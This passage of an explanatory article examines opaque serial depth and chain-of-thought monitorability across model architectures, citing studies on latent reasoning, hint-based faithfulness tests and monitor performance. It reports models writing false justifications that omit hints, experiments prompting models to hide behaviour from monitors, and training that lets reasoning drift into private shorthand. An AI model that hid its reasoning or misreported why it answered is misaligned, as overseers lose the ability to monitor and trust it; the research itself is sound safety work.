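The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Counted the same way, the loan network comes to at most 7.

Suppose the toy network runs twice, and the output of the first run is the input to the second. The whole computation is 18 steps long. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if a person can interpret the number that passes between the runs, and 18 if not.

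Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smaller one, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the largest model's limit.

The design matters far more. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of activations per token in a layer, T the number of tokens and K the number of reasoning steps.

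| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes its reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with drafts that people can interpret | Same as a single pass |
| Model with an uninterpretable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit in these terms |

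If the largest Gemma 3 model took 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden vectors, its limit would rise from about 12,000 to about 12 million.

The researchers also wrote a program to estimate depth. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights and 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, so they suggested that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite pattern for Gemma 4, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger dense one. All four numbers are upper limits, and the program overestimated Gemma 3's depth by about 28% compared with calculations by hand, so small differences between designs mean little.

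### Who decides what people can interpret

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the main weakness of their measure is that someone has to decide which steps count as interpretable. They suggest testing whether a reader of those steps can answer questions about what the model did, or asking whether training pushed the steps to resemble human writing. They expect both methods to require judgement.

DiffusionGemma's limit depends heavily on this decision. Like Steerling, the model fills in a block of text over several passes. Each pass gives the next a draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate words. The limit over 48 passes is 608,016 if these vectors count as uninterpretable, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, and 23,571, or 1.1 times, if they count as interpretable.

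Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They restricted each vector to the eight most likely tokens, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens above 3% probability also did no harm. Most of those tokens were the final word, a similar word or one from a nearby position. But the researchers found it harder to follow how the model reached an answer, because any word in the draft can change at any pass and later words can influence earlier ones.

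*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) puts DiffusionGemma in the high-depth group. Under its rule, a step counts as interpretable only if the model learned to produce it from human text or similar material, nobody has added new kinds of output, and nobody has altered the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail this test whatever an experiment later finds in them. The rule's advantage is that a company can apply it before training. Engels and colleagues have better evidence about this model, but they warn that their result may not hold for models trained differently.

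Even a step that everyone can interpret shows only an intermediate result. "Box 7" records what the small transformer had worked out by that point, but not how its four layers computed it.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some designers consider written reasoning wasteful. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer of a large model holds thousands of numbers. A method called Coconut therefore skips the writing. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut feeds the model's final hidden vector back in where the next word would go, without the model choosing a word. Such a vector can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, but it leaves no text for a person to read.

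The *full-bandwidth transformer* keeps the text and adds a second route. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each written token with the hidden vector that produced it:

next input = (W₁ × hidden vector) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through.

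Wang and colleagues point out that generating a given number of tokens takes about as many serial steps as before. However, a long computation no longer has to pass through the words, so a person who reads a normal-looking chain of thought can't tell from it how much reasoning happened outside the text.

The results so far are promising but come from small models. Full-bandwidth transformers with one billion weights matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra route added less than 1% to the computation per token, and the models often wrote shorter reasoning. It is still unknown whether the gain would hold in a model hundreds of times larger.

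*Looped transformers* are a milder change, and they can still write a chain of thought. They run some layers several times before producing the next token, which saves weights and lets them do more computation between written tokens. Running the whole network twice per token doubles the opaque serial depth, but running 60 layers twice instead of 120 different layers once leaves it about the same. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

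Kahn also reports that OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published the architecture. Among open models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000 on their version of the measure. In late 2026 those models still relied mainly on text for long reasoning, but savings like these give companies a commercial reason to move away from it.

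### Hints that the model doesn't mention

A model's written reasoning can omit what decided its answer. Researchers often test for this with hints. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the researchers ask again but begin with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably had an effect, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The researchers then measure how often the chain of thought mentions the hint, counting only the questions where the answer changed. If the hint changes 40 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in ten of those cases, the rate is 25%.

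Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that average rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in such an experiment, which Anthropic ran in April 2025. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hints it used in 39% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

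Zaman and Srivastava object to using hints this way in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). A hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to recall a true fact that favours C, and the model might then actually reason from that fact. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the share of faithful explanations. But someone who wants to know why the answer changed from B to C still needs to know about the professor's opinion.

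The rate also depends on which text researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword search of open models' output found acknowledgments of a hint in 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. The models and counting method differ from Anthropic's, so the figures don't show that newer models are more faithful. A keyword search would also count a response as acknowledging the hint if it mentioned the professor only to dismiss him. The figures do suggest that a company that shows users only the final answer hides much of the evidence.

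A more direct test is to change the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted into a step, it probably wasn't relying on that step.

### Tasks that need the text and tasks that don't

Following a hint takes very little reasoning. A model can pick up "C" from the prompt and choose it in a single pass, so nothing in the architecture makes it write about the professor. Likewise, nothing in the architecture made Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the method it used to add 36 and 59, and it described a different one. The small transformer with the boxes, however, fails on a long enough route unless it writes something down.

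Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 that support this distinction. The experiments used tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought. The experimenters looked for prompts that would make a model hide its behaviour from a monitor (a person or program that reads the reasoning) while still doing the task well. The models struggled to do both. So a chain of thought is better evidence about a long calculation or a complicated plan than about a small bias or a quick choice.

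The boundary between these tasks moves as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing out steps when they predict text better, and after some changes to the architecture. A task that once took a page of written reasoning may later take a single forward pass, and its intermediate steps then no longer appear in the text.

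### The same architecture after more training

*Monitorability* is the degree to which someone can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. It differs from faithfulness because an accurate explanation can still omit the fact a monitor needs, which a rambling and incomplete one may include. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

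Monitors don't always catch more violations when they can read the chain of thought. Exame describes a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it also received the other model's full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Nobody has published an explanation or the number of records, so the figures may not generalise. One possible explanation is that a plausible argument for an action persuades the monitor too.

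The architecture partly explains why monitors have reasoning text to read. Nobody programmed the reasoning, and the weights are no easier to read than those of any other large network, but the model has a limited number of layers, so it must write some tokens to carry out long reasoning. The architecture doesn't require those tokens to be readable. They are in English, and words such as "seven" have their usual meanings, because the model first learned to predict human writing.

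Later training can weaken that link. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a model for correct final answers. A model that wrote "box 7" whenever it meant box 3, and read its own notes the same way, would lose no reward, much as a network can add digits correctly while misreading them. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models get more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki has said he expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

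Suppose a company makes two copies of a transformer and trains one of them further until its chain of thought turns into a private shorthand. Both copies have the same layers and depth, but people can read only one copy's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of change out of their measure.

Training can also restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable because of earlier training. One had been trained to shorten its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. All three improved. However, the method may also reward false justifications, since one that ends in "so the answer is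 C" is highly informative about the output.
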